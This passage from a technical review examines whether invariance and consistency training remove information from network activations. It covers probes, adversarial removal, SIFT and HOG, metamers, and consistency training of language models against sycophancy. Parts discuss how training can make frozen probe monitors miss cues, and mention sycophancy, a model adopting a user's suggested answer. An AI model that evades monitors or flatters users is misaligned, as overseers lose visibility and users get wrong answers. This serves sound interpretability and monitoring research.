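The average activations with and without the hint move from 4 apart to 0.4 apart whether or not the noise shrinks, so the squared distance between them falls a hundredfold in both cases. Some consistency training methods use a loss based on such distances. A small invariance loss therefore does not show that a property is unreadable. Cosine similarity has the same weakness. If the rest of the vector has length 10, shifts of +0.2 and −0.2 give two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.9992, whether or not a probe can tell them apart.

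A trained network normally computes the same activation each time it processes the same prompt, so the "noise" consists of the effects of the prompt's other properties. These effects may also appear elsewhere in the vector. Suppose h₁ = ±0.2 + n and h₂ = n, where n has standard deviation 1. A probe that reads only h₁ is right 57.9% of the time, but a probe that computes h₁ − h₂ is always right. For Gaussian noise with covariance matrix Σ, the best accuracy is

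Φ( √(δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ) )

where δ is half the difference between the average vectors of the two classes. To find out how readable a property is, a researcher has to measure the noise in every direction as well as the size of the shift.

A weak signal can look like no signal when the test set is small. An accuracy of 57.9% is only 1.6 standard errors above chance on 100 test prompts, but it is five standard errors above chance on 1,000. Averaging can also make a weak signal easier to read. If 100 token positions carry the same shift of ±0.2 with independent noise, their average has a noise level of 0.1, and accuracy returns to 97.7%.

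Choi and colleagues prove that when a linear probe perfectly separates two equally common classes, its estimate of mutual information is off by less than e^(−d), where d is the gap between the scores it gives to the two classes. Larger weights widen this gap and so make up for a shrunken representation. But many researchers penalise large weights when they fit probes, which can make a shrunken property look lost unless they rescale the activations first.

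### Adversarial training and a fresh classifier

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, showed that a classifier's failure can be misleading. They trained a small recurrent network to encode tweets and predict either the sentiment of emojis deleted from the tweet or whether the tweet had mentioned another user. They also tried to remove the tweeter's race, gender or age group from the encoding. The race labels were inferred automatically from location and wording, so they largely reflected dialect.

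During training, a second classifier, the adversary, learned to predict the attribute from the encoder's output. The encoder was trained to help with the main task and to make the adversary fail, using the loss

L_task − λ L_adversary

where λ sets the strength of the adversarial part. The adversary's accuracy soon fell to about 50%, which is chance. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the same architecture on the same data. The table gives the new classifier's accuracy in per cent, for encoders trained with and without the adversary.

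| Main task | Attribute | Without adversary | With adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5 | 56.0 |
| Mentions | Race | 71.5 | 63.1 |
| Mentions | Gender | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| Mentions | Age | 59.4 | 57.3 |

Adversarial training weakened the attributes but did not remove them. If a single Gaussian direction carried race in the mention task, the fall in accuracy from 71.5% to 63.1% would mean that a/s had dropped from 0.57 to 0.33. The new classifier had no more capacity than the adversary, so a non-linear encoding cannot explain why the new classifier did better. A likely reason is that it trained on a fixed encoder, while the adversary had to keep up with one that changed at every step.

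Stronger adversaries did not solve the problem. Five adversaries at once reduced the new classifier's accuracy on race in the sentiment task from 56.0% to 54.8%, and with ten, the network could no longer learn its main task.

Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2019), including Elazar, questioned what the new classifiers had found. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, they applied classifiers for gender and age to other collections of text. After adversarial training, the gender classifier scored 53.7% on held-out tweets from the original collection, but between 48.3% and 52.6% on five other collections. Even without an adversary, accuracy on age fell from 67.9% to about 51% on blogs, reviews and social media posts. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the classifiers relied on correlations specific to one sample.

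They did not retest race, for which Elazar and Goldberg had obtained 59.7% on new tweets from the same corpus. A classifier trained directly on the blogs or reviews might have done better, so the encodings of those texts may still have contained information about age or gender. But the results do show that a probe needs testing on an independent sample before its success counts as evidence that a layer encodes a property in general.

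### Frozen and retrained probes

A frozen probe is at a greater disadvantage than an adversary because it does not adapt to the changed layer at all. In the Gaussian example with a = 2 and s = 1, the best logistic regression estimates the probability that a hint is present as σ(4h), where h is the activation along the relevant direction. A monitor that raises an alarm when this probability exceeds 0.9 catches 93% of the prompts with a hint. If training then shrinks both a and s tenfold, the same monitor catches only about 0.02% of them, although a retrained probe would be as accurate as before.

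Rotation has a similar but milder effect. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) compares a direction associated with reasoning, as opposed to memorisation, before and after reinforcement learning, and reports an average cosine of only about 0.45 between the two. If a property's direction turned this far in the Gaussian example, with equal noise in all directions, a frozen probe would register a shift of only 0.9 and score 81.6%, while a retrained probe would still score 97.7%.

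Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found a much larger gap when they tried to delete information about language. They used 250 school mathematics problems, each in eleven languages, and four open language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. From translations of a different set of problems, they estimated ten directions that distinguished the languages' average activations. They then removed these directions from the activation at the last token of each prompt:

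h′ = h − U Uᵀ h

The columns of U are the ten directions, each of length 1 and perpendicular to the others. Before the removal, a logistic regression identified the language of every held-out prompt. After it, the same frozen probe scored between 24.3% and 35.7% on three models and 94.6% on the fourth, compared with about 9% for chance. Retrained probes scored above 99.7% in every setting, even with up to 100 directions removed.

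Removing ten random directions did not affect the frozen probes. The researchers also removed the ten directions along which activations varied most, which they found without using language labels. This lowered the frozen probes' accuracy to between 18.6% and 36.4% on the same three models. A frozen probe's failure therefore does not show that the deleted directions were specific to language.

Punglia and colleagues removed the directions with a formula, but training can reorganise a whole network, so we cannot infer from their result how thoroughly training removes a property. They also estimated the directions on one set of problems and ran the probes on another, which may have left some language differences in place. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a similar outcome for probes that detect whether a statement is true. Probes refitted after the removal of one direction gave the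 same pattern of results.

Probes on models that have been trained further usually show a smaller gap. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714 during reinforcement learning on coding tasks when the researchers kept it frozen, and to 0.792 when they refitted it at each stage. The researchers warn against attributing the 0.072 that refitting did not recover to lost information and the rest of the drop to rotation. Some of the remaining loss could come from a non-linear encoding, for example, in which case the information would still be there.

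A retrained probe's success can also hide a change in the representation. *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models* (2026) trained models on a series of tasks and fitted new probes for the old ones. The probes recovered much of the information needed for earlier tasks, but their success did not show whether the representation had stayed the same or had shifted and remained readable. Checking whether an existing monitor still works also requires testing the original probe without retraining it.

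A probe retrained at one token position can still miss information at another. *Represented but misread* (2026) fitted probes for a text's authorship before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Probes at the text's own positions did about as well after post-training as before, but retrained probes at the last position, from which the model produces its answer, did worse on at least one collection of texts in four of six model families. A researcher who probed only the last token could mistake this for a loss from the whole model. Many probes at the text positions already had perfect scores, so only the harder texts could have revealed a small decline there.

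### Non-linear encodings and probes that learn the task

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) provide evidence in *Amnesic Probing* that information can survive when no linear probe can find it. They worked with BERT, an early transformer trained to predict hidden words. To remove a property from a layer, they fitted a linear probe, deleted the directions it used and repeated this until a new linear probe did no better than guessing the most common label.

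When researchers removed part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers and let the later layers run as usual, linear probes at those later layers lost only 5.7 to 12.7 percentage points of accuracy. Later layers cannot create information about the input, so this information must have survived the removal. Some of it may have passed through BERT's special tokens, which the researchers did not edit, but a non-linear encoding is the more obvious explanation. Later probes recovered much less when BERT could not see the word itself, reaching only 32.7% to 42.1% accuracy after removal from the second layer.

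*What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?* (2024) found that after projection removes a concept, examples tend to end up near examples of the opposite category. Methods that exploit this pattern can sometimes recover the original labels.

Larger probes can detect such encodings, but they may also learn the task themselves. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. For a probe that predicts parts of speech, they assign every distinct word a random tag, which it keeps wherever it occurs. If "cat" receives the tag for verbs, the correct answer for every "cat" in the control task is "verb". The tags have no linguistic basis, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

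selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Reducing the hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy on parts of speech by 0.1 points. Dropout, the most common way to regularize such probes, did not reliably raise selectivity.

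Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Linear probes identified parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher for the second, at 31.4 points. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes did slightly better on the first layer because it makes individual words easier to recognise.

Control tasks have their own problems. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that probes a language model through prompts scored 74.48% on a control task. This made it look like the least selective probe, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on the task's random labels must come entirely from the probe. *Pareto Probing* (2020) recommends judging probes by the trade-off between accuracy and complexity, since researchers can otherwise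 make either number look good by letting the other get worse.

The choice of control also depends on which shortcut a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Early states succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, with an average AUROC difference of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

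Information can be present in a layer even when a probe's selectivity is low. A large probe can memorise the part of speech of each word, but only if the layer identifies the words. Its high score therefore rules out the claim that the part-of-speech information is gone, though it does not show that the layer organises words that way. Similarly, an image probe may identify a photograph and give the usual colour it has memorised for it. A better test includes several recoloured copies of each photograph, because memorisation cannot help a probe tell the copies apart if the encoder is exactly invariant to colour.

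### Information that the model does not use

A property can be easy to read even when the model's task does not require it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the decision. A probe on a network trained on this version still distinguished past from present with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on an equal amount of ordinary data.

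Much of this information came from pretrained word vectors. When the researchers started with random word vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell to 61–64%, again with little difference between the two kinds of training data. In an artificial task with strings of letters, probes could also detect a randomly inserted letter that had no bearing on the answer. Smaller representations retained less of this irrelevant information. The networks' training did not specifically reward removing it, whereas invariance training can.

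Elazar and colleagues tested whether BERT uses a property by removing it from the final layer and measuring how well the model could still predict words. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions. All figures are percentages, and the last three columns show word-prediction accuracy.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Unedited model | Property removed | Random directions removed |
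|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech (coarse) | 92.3 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Phrase beginnings | 85.1 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Phrase endings | 83.1 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could easily find phrase boundaries, but removing that information did not hurt the model's word prediction. Removing part-of-speech information did far more damage than removing random directions, which suggests that the model used it. The evidence that the model used grammatical relations is weaker than the low prediction score suggests, because the procedure deleted 738 directions and deleting random directions instead was almost as harmful.

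In these tests, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When the researchers masked that word, as in most of BERT's training, removing information about phrase endings lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries slightly when the word is masked.

After invariance training, a model may respond as if a hint were absent even though a probe can still read the hint from its activations. Reading the hint with a probe is not enough to show that it affects the response.

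### Which claims of "discarded" hold up

Some of the earlier evidence for lost information holds up well. Ericsson and colleagues could recover little about the spotlight's colour from their Appearance model (R² = 0.22), even with newly trained regressions that can fit curved relationships. A moved direction or a simple non-linear encoding is therefore unlikely to explain the loss, although some colour information remains.

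Chen and colleagues also used new non-linear probes, so their rotation result is good evidence that SimCLR's projection head removed nearly all readable information about the angle. But the angle was still readable from the backbone.

Results from linear probes alone can show that information became harder to read linearly, but not that it is gone. Training on rotated images made the angle harder to read linearly in Xiao and colleagues' network, but a larger probe might have recovered it. Bordes and colleagues found a decline inside the backbone in how well linear probes could read the spotlight's hue, but this could be partly because the hue was encoded non-linearly or in the spatial arrangement that pooling removed.

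Small distances between the representations of altered versions of an input do not prove that information has been lost, as the rotation results for Chaudhry's vision transformer illustrate. An adversary that performs at chance and a frozen probe that stops working after training are similarly weak evidence.

These experiments best support the claim that some invariance training makes certain properties much harder to recover, even with new and moderately flexible probes. None of them shows that a trained backbone contains no information about a property.

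## How far the comparison with hand-designed features holds

Proving that a hand-designed feature discards a property can take one line of algebra. Proving it for a trained network is hard, because nobody wrote down the rule the network uses to transform images. Computer vision relied on hand-designed features for decades before neural networks replaced them, and some of the most successful were built to ignore brightness, contrast and small shifts in position. If those losses did no harm, the losses from invariance training may be harmless too.

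### How SIFT and HOG work

SIFT, the Scale Invariant Feature Transform, finds distinctive points in an image and describes the patch around each one, so that a program can find the same points in another photograph. *Distinctive Image Features from Scale-Invariant Keypoints* (Lowe, 2004) gives the full procedure. The program blurs the image by different amounts and subtracts neighbouring versions. The candidate keypoints are the places where the result is larger or smaller than at all 26 neighbours in position and blur. The amount of blur sets each keypoint's scale, and the most common direction of brightness change around it sets its orientation. The program measures the patch relative to this scale and orientation, so a turned or enlarged photograph gives roughly the same description.

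The description itself takes four steps.

| Step | What the program does | What stops affecting the result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Computes the direction and strength of brightness change at 16×16 points from pixel differences | A constant added to every pixel |
| Histograms | Divides the points into 4×4 squares and adds up the gradient strengths in eight directions for each | Much of the exact position of each edge |
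| Normalisation | Divides the resulting 4×4×8 = 128 numbers by the length of the vector | A constant that multiplies every pixel |
| Capping | Reduces any number above 0.2 to 0.2 and normalises again | Much of the relative strength of the largest gradients |

Lowe added the last step because camera saturation and uneven lighting can greatly change the strength of some gradients but are less likely to change their direction. The cap is fairly low, given that each of the 128 numbers would be 0.088 if they were all equal.

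Dalal and Triggs introduced the histogram of oriented gradients (HOG) in 2005 for detecting people. HOG uses much the same steps. It covers the whole image with a regular grid of cells instead of selecting keypoints, and it normalises over blocks of 2×2 cells. It does not rotate patches to a standard orientation, so its features change when the image is rotated.

If a row of pixels has values 10, 20, 40, doubling its contrast and then adding 40 to every pixel to brighten it gives 60, 80, 120. The differences between neighbouring pixels are (10, 20) in the original row and (20, 40) in the new one, so the subtraction has removed the added 40. These vectors have lengths of about 22.4 and 44.7, and dividing each by its own length removes the change in contrast, giving about (0.447, 0.894) for both rows.

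No probe can distinguish the two rows using only the normalised vectors. A probe on the differences could still identify which row had more contrast, but it could not distinguish 10, 20, 40 from 60, 70, 90. An engineer who needed the contrast later could store the original length next to the normalised vector.

Position is lost less completely. A gradient can move by up to four sample points and still contribute to the same histogram. But Lowe's program also divides each gradient between neighbouring histograms according to its distance from their centres, so that the description does not change abruptly when an edge crosses a border. The centres are four points apart, so moving an edge by one point shifts about a quarter of its weight to the next histogram. If a patch contained only one edge, these weights would be enough to work out its position. With many edges, only the summed weights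 remain, so different arrangements can give the same description.

### The argument from engineering

The people who designed these features knew that invariance discards information. Lowe criticises an earlier method, by Schmid and Mohr, for this reason, because it used only measurements unaffected by rotation. SIFT instead measures everything relative to the keypoint's orientation and records that orientation separately, along with the position and scale. The object-recognition program uses this record to find at least three keypoints that agree on an object's position and pose. The system as a whole therefore still uses the rotation information that the 128 numbers leave out. SIE later made a similar division inside a trained network, with separate invariant and equivariant parts.

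There is also good evidence that discarding position helped. Lowe describes experiments by Edelman, Intrator and Poggio on computer models of objects and animals. After a 20-degree rotation in depth, comparing gradients point by point recognised 35% of the objects, and allowing the gradients to shift raised this to 94%. In his own tests, Lowe varied the amount of detail in the description and matched keypoints against a database of 40,000. For a flat surface tilted by 50 degrees, accuracy improved as detail increased up to the 4×4 grid with eight directions. Beyond that, more detail could make matching worse because the description became more sensitive to distortion.

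The comparison with neural networks is close because some hand-designed features can be implemented as networks. In *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014) rebuilt HOG and a version of SIFT computed on a regular grid as convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. They used mostly standard parts, and the outputs were numerically indistinguishable from those of the usual software. In this sense, the SIFT description is a small network whose weights an engineer chose. Any objection to invariance in itself would also apply to SIFT, even though SIFT worked.

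### Reconstructing images from features

We can't tell how much information a feature keeps just by knowing what it discards. Several groups have studied this by inverting features, or reconstructing an image from its features alone.

Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues (2012), in *Inverting and Visualizing Features for Object Detection*, developed a technique for HOG that later papers call HOGgles. Their program learns two matching sets of building blocks, U for image patches and V for HOG features, such that the same coefficients α describe both:

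x = Uα and y = Vα

To invert the features y, it finds a small number of coefficients that reproduce y from V and applies them to U. The researchers asked people to name the objects in 2,000 image regions, covering 20 categories, from their reconstructions. People were right 38% of the time, compared with 19% when they saw the usual diagram of HOG features and 5% by chance. Doctoral students in computer vision reached 23% with the diagram. The features therefore contain a good deal of information that the diagram doesn't show. They may contain more than the 38% suggests, since a better reconstruction could have improved people's accuracy.

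Mahendran and Vedaldi used a more general method. They start from random noise and adjust the image by gradient descent until its features match the target features Φ₀, minimising

‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + λR(x)

where Φ computes the features and R penalises images that look unnatural, for example because neighbouring pixels differ too abruptly. They report the remaining distance between the two sets of features as a percentage of the average distance between different images. For HOG this error was 28%, compared with 66% for HOGgles. It fell to 11% when they modified HOG to divide each gradient between neighbouring directions, as SIFT does, instead of assigning it to one. SIFT on a grid also had an error of 11% and gave more detailed pictures, which the researchers attribute to HOG's heavier normalisation.

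A low error of this kind only means the program found an image with nearly the same features. If the features are very invariant, many images qualify, and the program may return one that looks quite different from the original. Mahendran and Vedaldi's results for AlexNet, an early image network trained on ImageNet labels, show this. The last layer had the lowest error, 8.5%, but its reconstructions contained several copies of the object in different places and at different sizes. Reconstructions from the convolutional layers were blurry but faithful.

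Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, therefore measured the distance between the images themselves. They trained a network f to predict the image x from its features φ by minimising the average of ‖x − f(φ)‖². The prediction that minimises this error is the average of all natural images with those features, so details the features don't determine come out blurred. As a fraction of the average distance between test images, their network's error was 0.24 for HOG and 0.28 for SIFT. HOGgles had an error of 0.61 and Mahendran and Vedaldi's method 0.63, so the latter came no closer to the original image even though it matched the features much more closely.

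Dosovitskiy and Brox's reconstructions often had the right brightness, and even the right colours for sky, grass and trees, although the program had converted every image to greyscale before computing the features. The colours cannot have come directly from the features; the inversion network had learned which colours usually go with which textures. Where texture didn't indicate colour, as with people's clothes, the network sometimes left areas grey or gave them the wrong colour.

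Brightness was harder to explain, because HOG's normalisation includes a small constant that could preserve some brightness information. When the researchers multiplied the input images by 10 and by 0.1, the reconstructions hardly changed. Two copies of a photograph that differ only in exposure therefore give almost the same reconstruction, which can match the brightness of at most one of them. A colour probe that predicts colour from vehicle type has the same problem.

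Still, HOG and SIFT keep enough information about edges, shapes and textures to reconstruct recognisable pictures, so even features with several exact invariances can keep much of the information in an image.

### How the features change when the image changes

Some information also survives in a rearranged form. Lenc and Vedaldi tested whether a linear map could predict how HOG features change when an image is rotated or rescaled. They learned each map from 1,000 images, and the best maps computed each new feature from only five of the original features.

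They then trained a linear classifier to distinguish cats' faces from dogs' faces and rotated the test images. The classifier soon failed. When the researchers corrected the features with the learned map M, it did nearly as well as on the original images at every angle and size. The correction can also go into the classifier, because

w·(Mh) = (Mᵀw)·h

In other words, a frozen probe w that stopped working after a known rotation needs only new weights Mᵀw, without any new labels.

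AlexNet's early layers responded to changes in image orientation much as HOG did, but the resemblance weakened with depth. Turning photographs upside down raised the network's error from 43% to 75%. A learned linear map after the first convolutional layer brought the error back to 43%, but after the fifth the best map reached only 51%. For 90-degree rotations, the figures were 44% and 53%.

### Learned invariance depends on the training data

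SIFT's invariance to brightness and contrast follows from subtraction and division, so it holds for photographs, X-ray images and random noise, apart from rounding and saturated pixels. But Lowe claims only partial invariance to viewpoint. He reports that on flat surfaces, SIFT still matched more than half of the keypoints correctly at a tilt of 50 degrees. A user can read these limits before using the features.

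A trained network's invariance depends on the images it was trained on. The table gives the percentage of channels (each the output of one filter across the whole image) that Lenc and Vedaldi found approximately invariant to a transformation in each of AlexNet's convolutional layers. They counted channels as invariant if treating them as unchanged by the transformation made the network's classification at most 5% worse.

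| Layer | Left-right flip | Upside-down flip | Rotation by 90° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.2 | 55.2 | 43.8 |
| 2 | 51.2 | 17.6 | 10.5 |
| 3 | 62.0 | 34.4 | 31.3 |
| 4 | 89.3 | 32.3 | 26.3 |
| 5 | 99.6 | 18.4 | 21.9 |

A mirrored photograph of a street still looks like a street, and the network learned to treat it like the original. It had no such experience with upside-down photographs. Horizontal and vertical flips are almost the same mathematically, so a designer could have built in either one just as easily. The researchers moved each channel's values to their mirrored positions before obtaining the 99.6% figure, so it does not mean that the layer discarded the image's layout. They also note that exact invariance almost never occurred.

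More recent measurements also indicate that training gives only approximate invariance. *SEIS* calibrates its invariance score so that an unchanged representation scores about 1. Augmentation produced a score of 0.41 in the deepest layer of a classification network, which is far from exact invariance. However, the score compares spatial patterns and does not translate directly into probe accuracy.

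Studies agree less about whether learned invariance holds on unfamiliar inputs. *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (2025) cites a 2023 finding that invariance learned from augmentation deteriorates when the data change. Its own experiments, with two-layer networks trained on handwritten digits, suggest that the learned invariance is fairly robust, although non-linear networks needed more data to acquire it. The pathology encoders that Filiot and colleagues fine-tuned also became more robust on images from medical centres outside the fine-tuning data. Learned invariance may well extend beyond the training set, but researchers have to test how far. For a language model, they could move a hint to a part of the prompt where it never appeared in training.

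### Where the loss happens

SIFT loses contrast when it normalises its histograms, so an engineer who needs the contrast can take the histograms from just before that step. In a trained network the loss is usually gradual. In the *SEIS* measurements on a ResNet-18 trained to classify small photographs, the invariance score rises from about 0.11 in the early layers to 0.34 in the deepest one. Over the same layers, the equivariance score, which measures how well a linear map relates the original and transformed representations, falls from about 0.95. Both patterns appeared within the first ten passes through the training data and then changed little. A researcher could not cut the network at any single layer and be sure of avoiding the loss.

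Invariance does not have to grow with every layer. In Lenc and Vedaldi's table, AlexNet's second layer has a smaller share of invariant channels than its first for all three transformations. They suggest this can happen because spatial pooling, which merges neighbouring positions, does not necessarily preserve a channel's invariance.

Dosovitskiy and Brox found a sharper drop, with reconstruction error roughly doubling from AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer to its first fully connected layer, where each number depends on the whole image. To find out whether the network's structure or its training caused such losses, they also trained encoders with the same structure together with the inversion network, only to preserve the image. The fifth layer of these encoders allowed almost perfect reconstruction. Most of the loss at that layer in the ordinary AlexNet must therefore come from its training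 to classify images.

Some of the loss came from the network's structure rather than its training, however. Even the encoders trained for reconstruction had a fairly high error at the first layer. Dosovitskiy and Brox attribute this to the layer's filters moving four pixels at a time and to the pooling that follows. An engineer chose both settings, and the loss they cause occurs at a known step, as in SIFT.

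Dosovitskiy and Brox could reconstruct the colours and rough positions of large objects even from AlexNet's last layers, whereas Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions from the same depth had lost both. This is probably because colour had only a small effect on these layers. An image with the wrong colours can still have nearly matching features, so a program that accepts any such image can get the colour wrong. A network trained to predict the image can learn to use the weak colour signal, though it may again have inferred some of the colour from the type of object.

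### Invariances that nobody chose

Someone who trains a network to ignore hue knows at least one thing it should be invariant to, but the network may also learn unintended invariances. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) looked for these without deciding in advance what they might be.

A model metamer is an input that differs from a natural image or sound but produces nearly the same activations at some stage of a network. To make one, the researchers recorded the activations for a natural image, then started from random noise and changed it by gradient descent until its activations matched. Once the match at one stage is good enough, all later stages match too. They accepted a metamer only if its activations matched the original's far more closely than those of random pairs of natural inputs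 match each other, and if the network assigned the metamer and the original to the same class. The correlation between the two sets of activations was typically close to 1. The method resembles Mahendran and Vedaldi's, but the search does not have to produce a natural-looking image, because the aim is to see how strange an equivalent input can be.

People then assigned each image to one of 16 categories. In one experiment, 22 participants saw metamers from five standard image networks, and in another, 21 participants saw metamers from five networks trained on larger datasets. Recognition was often good for metamers from early stages, but it declined with depth and was close to chance (1 in 16, or about 6%) at the latest stages. The networks classified these metamers as accurately as they did natural images. Many of the late-stage metamers looked like noise, and people's errors followed no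 detectable pattern.

The results for sound were similar. Twenty participants tried to identify a word from a list of 793, and their accuracy fell markedly for metamers from the late stages of two speech networks. Metamers from networks trained without labels were also hard to recognise, so training on categories cannot be the only cause. Changing a network's training or structure made its metamers easier to recognise, but never as easy as natural inputs.

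Part of each network's invariance is specific to that network. If the invariances came only from the task, other networks trained for the same task should recognise its metamers, but Feather and colleagues found that they often did not. How well these other networks did also predicted how well people would do. This is evidence that the differences between people and networks do not arise only because people lack an invariance that the task requires. *MAME*, a later study of metamers, still refers to numerous reports of differences between people and advanced networks.

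Even a network that has metamers may retain some trace of the difference between noise and a photograph. A correlation close to 1 still allows small differences, and a probe trained to tell metamers from natural images might find them. Feather and colleagues show only that the network's own classification does not depend on the difference. Metamers are also unusual inputs produced by a search, and a probe run on ordinary photographs would rarely receive anything like them.

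Hand-designed features have unplanned equivalences too. Mahendran and Vedaldi cite work by Tatu and colleagues in which constructed noise gave any two images nearly identical SIFT features. Some of the confusions in HOG, unlike most metamers, occur with ordinary photographs. Vondrick and colleagues inverted the features of regions that a detector had wrongly labelled as cars, including part of a lake, and the reconstructions looked like cars. They conclude that more data or a better learning algorithm would probably not correct these errors, because the features of these regions are too similar to those of cars.

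Designed and learned invariance therefore differ in degree on this point. Nobody listed all the images that SIFT maps to the same descriptor, but anyone can work through its short formula for a suspected pair and see which step makes them alike. With a large network, one can compute the activations and find that they match, but the match depends on millions of learned weights, so the reason for it is harder to find.

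### Listing what a layer discards

SIFT's history is a good reason not to treat invariance as a defect in itself, but a much weaker reason to assume that a particular trained layer has lost only what its designers intended. SIFT's users could tell from the method that its descriptions ignore brightness and contrast, and Lowe names colour as a useful property to add. Anyone who builds on a trained layer also needs to know what it ignores, but has to find out by experiment.

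For properties that someone can name in advance, this means changing one property at a time in many inputs and fitting new probes to the layer that will be used. AlexNet responds differently to the two kinds of flip, which shows why each transformation needs its own test. Reconstructions and metamers can then suggest properties that nobody thought to include. The results apply only to the layer and kinds of input tested, so the list needs checking again after further training.

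SIFT stores orientations separately, so they remain available if a task needs them. If a network discards a property that turns out to matter, its user can do something similar by adding features from an earlier layer or from a second network, as Ericsson and colleagues did.

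## Does consistency training remove cues from a language model's activations?

In a language model, the nuisance is often a cue in the prompt that suggests an answer without giving valid evidence for it. If a user writes "I think the answer is (B)" above a multiple-choice question, the model may choose B even when it would have answered correctly without the remark, which researchers call sycophancy. Whether a probe can still detect the cue after consistency training depends on what the training compares and at which layers and tokens.

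### One prompt pair, five training methods

Suppose the clean prompt is "Which planet is closest to the Sun? (A) Mercury (B) Venus". The cued prompt is the same question with "I think the answer is (B)." in front of it. The original model (before consistency training) answers A to the clean prompt and B to the cued one. All five methods in the table are meant to make the model answer A to both.

| Method | What training makes similar | Where |
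|---|---|---|
| BCT | The words of the response | Output |
| ACT | Residual-stream activations | Every layer, only at tokens after the cue |
| AttCT | Attention weights | Every layer, only at tokens in both prompts |
| MLPCT | Activations inside the MLP blocks | Every layer, only at tokens in both prompts |
| RMCT | How often the model gives the cued answer | Final answer |

Chua and colleagues introduced bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) in 2024. BCT samples the original model's response to the clean prompt, for example an explanation that ends in A. It then fine-tunes the model to give the same response, word for word, to the cued prompt. The loss, −log p(response | cued prompt), has no term for the model's activations.

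Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, proposed activation consistency training (ACT), which compares activations instead of words. Let h_{ℓ,t}(x) be the residual stream of the model in training at layer ℓ and token t of prompt x, and let h⁰ be the same quantity in the original model. The loss is

L_ACT = average over ℓ and t of ‖ h_{ℓ,t}(cued) − h⁰_{ℓ,t}(clean) ‖²

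The original model's activations serve as fixed targets. The loss covers only the prompt, so ACT needs no example responses.

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, added two methods that act on the parts of each layer. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to the current one, and each head distributes a total weight of 1 over the tokens it draws on. Attention consistency training (AttCT) makes these weights similar for the two prompts. It measures the difference between two sets of weights P and Q by their Jensen–Shannon divergence,

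JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), with M = ½(P + Q)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The result is zero when P and Q are identical.

The other part of a layer, the MLP block, processes each token separately. MLP consistency training (MLPCT) minimises 1 minus the cosine similarity between the block's hidden activations for the two prompts. Cosine similarity ignores length, so the activations can differ in length without raising the loss. Gautam and colleagues trained only the attention weights, so the model could lower the loss only by changing what attention adds to each token's representation.

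Rate-matching consistency training (RMCT), from Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, places the fewest demands on the response. The program samples many responses to each prompt and computes how often they give the cued answer, p_cued and p_clean. Reinforcement learning then rewards each response to the cued prompt by

r = −(p_cued − p_clean)(T − p_cued)

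where T is 1 if the response gives the cued answer and 0 otherwise. If the model chooses B in 40% of responses to the cued prompt and 5% of responses to the clean one, a response that chooses B receives −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21 and any other receives −0.35 × (−0.4) = +0.14. Training makes B less common until the two rates agree. What the model writes before its answer does not affect the reward.

### ACT covers every layer but not every token

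Unlike SimCLR's loss, ACT's loss averages over all layers, but it leaves out some tokens. When Irpan and colleagues tried to match activations at all token positions, the model's behaviour diverged, so they restricted the loss to the longest ending that the two prompts share. In the planet example, this ending starts at "Which" and includes the question, the options and the markers that close the user's turn. If the cue came after the options, the shared ending would contain only the closing markers.

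Irpan and colleagues did not test how this affects probes, but we can infer some of it from the loss function. If training reached a loss of exactly zero, the trained model's activations for the cued prompt would match the original model's activations for the clean prompt at every shared token. A frozen probe at one of these tokens would give the cued prompt the score it used to give the clean prompt, and miss the cue. A retrained probe might still detect the cue, because the loss does not include the trained model's activations for the clean prompt. If training changed those, the two prompts would still produce different vectors.

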